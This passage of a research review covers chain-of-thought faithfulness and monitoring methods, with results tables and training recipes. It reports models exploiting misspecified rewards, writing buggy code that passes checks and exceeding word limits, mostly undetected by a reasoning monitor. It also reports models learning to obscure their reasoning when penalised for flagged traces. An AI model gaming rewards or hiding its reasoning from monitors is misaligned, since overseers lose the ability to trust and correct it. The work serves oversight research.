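Training alone hardly increased the answer's dependence on the trace. The mask had a far larger effect, but partly by construction, because a model that can't attend to the question and is given only dots in place of the reasoning has little information beyond the answer options. The training method differs from those of Jia and colleagues, so the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that a model can keep using a direct route from the question to the answer after training meant to discourage it.

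### Answering from the text alone

Developers can close both unwritten routes by removing the question before the model answers and recomputing the trace's states from its words. *CASE* reports that this lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.8% on those science questions and from 86.8% to 85.6% on a harder set, which is three and six fewer correct answers out of 500. The researchers still prefer the mask because it scored better on most of their faithfulness tests. One of those tests is hard to interpret because, on the easier set, replacing the question changed 20% of answers even in the version that removes the question first. The test must therefore also detect something other than direct use of the question.

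Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, built this restriction into training. The model reads the question and writes a trace, then has to predict the answer from the trace alone. Reinforcement learning rewards traces that make the right answer more likely. They compared the result with a version that could still read the question when answering:

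| Test | Question visible | Trace only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Arithmetic | 97.0% | 98.0% |

The restriction lowered the MMLU score by 13 points but did not lower scores on two other tests, so a developer would have to measure the loss on each kind of task. The model could still hide information in its choice of words. Viteri and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because traces written by Llama also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answers.

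This would be harder to apply to a coding agent, which needs its instructions and files throughout its work. A developer can't remove the prompt before every action unless the trace restates everything the agent needs.

### Other training methods, and whether they reduce cheating

The four training changes don't seem to have been independently replicated, and they were applied only to models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Several rival methods appeared in 2026. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes giving less weight to training examples that mainly teach the model the answer and contribute little to its intermediate steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that methods generally target one criterion (reasoning format or procedure), which makes their results hard to compare.

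In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing reasoning tokens that its answer depends on. They weaken attention to the whole reasoning trace, then find which tokens the model needs to attend to again to recover the right answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this made traces 44% to 46% shorter and left accuracy almost unchanged. They haven't yet tested whether the shorter traces are more faithful. They also warn that the reward may discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which can mark the point where a model corrects itself.

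In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using rewards that contradicted the stated task. For example, one reward favored code that passed some tests but failed at least one. The models learned to exploit these rewards in 87% of responses on average, but a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. Some models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about staying within the limit.

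Their remedy doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance:

1. After a first training run, another language model reads responses with high and low rewards and writes eight guesses at what the reward favours.
2. The researchers keep the guess that most increases an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt.
3. They train the original model again. It sees this description while writing half of its responses, but the update uses the prompt without it, so the model learns to state the goal itself.

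The monitor flagged 85% of exploiting responses, up from 18%. The aim of producing a buggy solution now appeared openly in some traces. But the models still exploited the reward in 79% of responses, and most of the small decrease came from one model on one task. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, particularly on a task that involved judging other models' answers.

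Making cheating more visible is useful if the developer then repairs the tests or blocks the response. Penalising the model whenever a monitor flags its trace is riskier. Yan and Hewitt cite several studies in which models trained this way learned to obscure their reasoning.

A monitor can also fail when the trace influences the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal direction linked to one of its reasoning steps changed 15 of its 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11, which is some evidence that the step influenced the verdicts. Yet a panel of three OpenAI models, which had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, graded the analyses correctly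 only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Two human annotators agreed with each other much more closely than the panel agreed with either of them.
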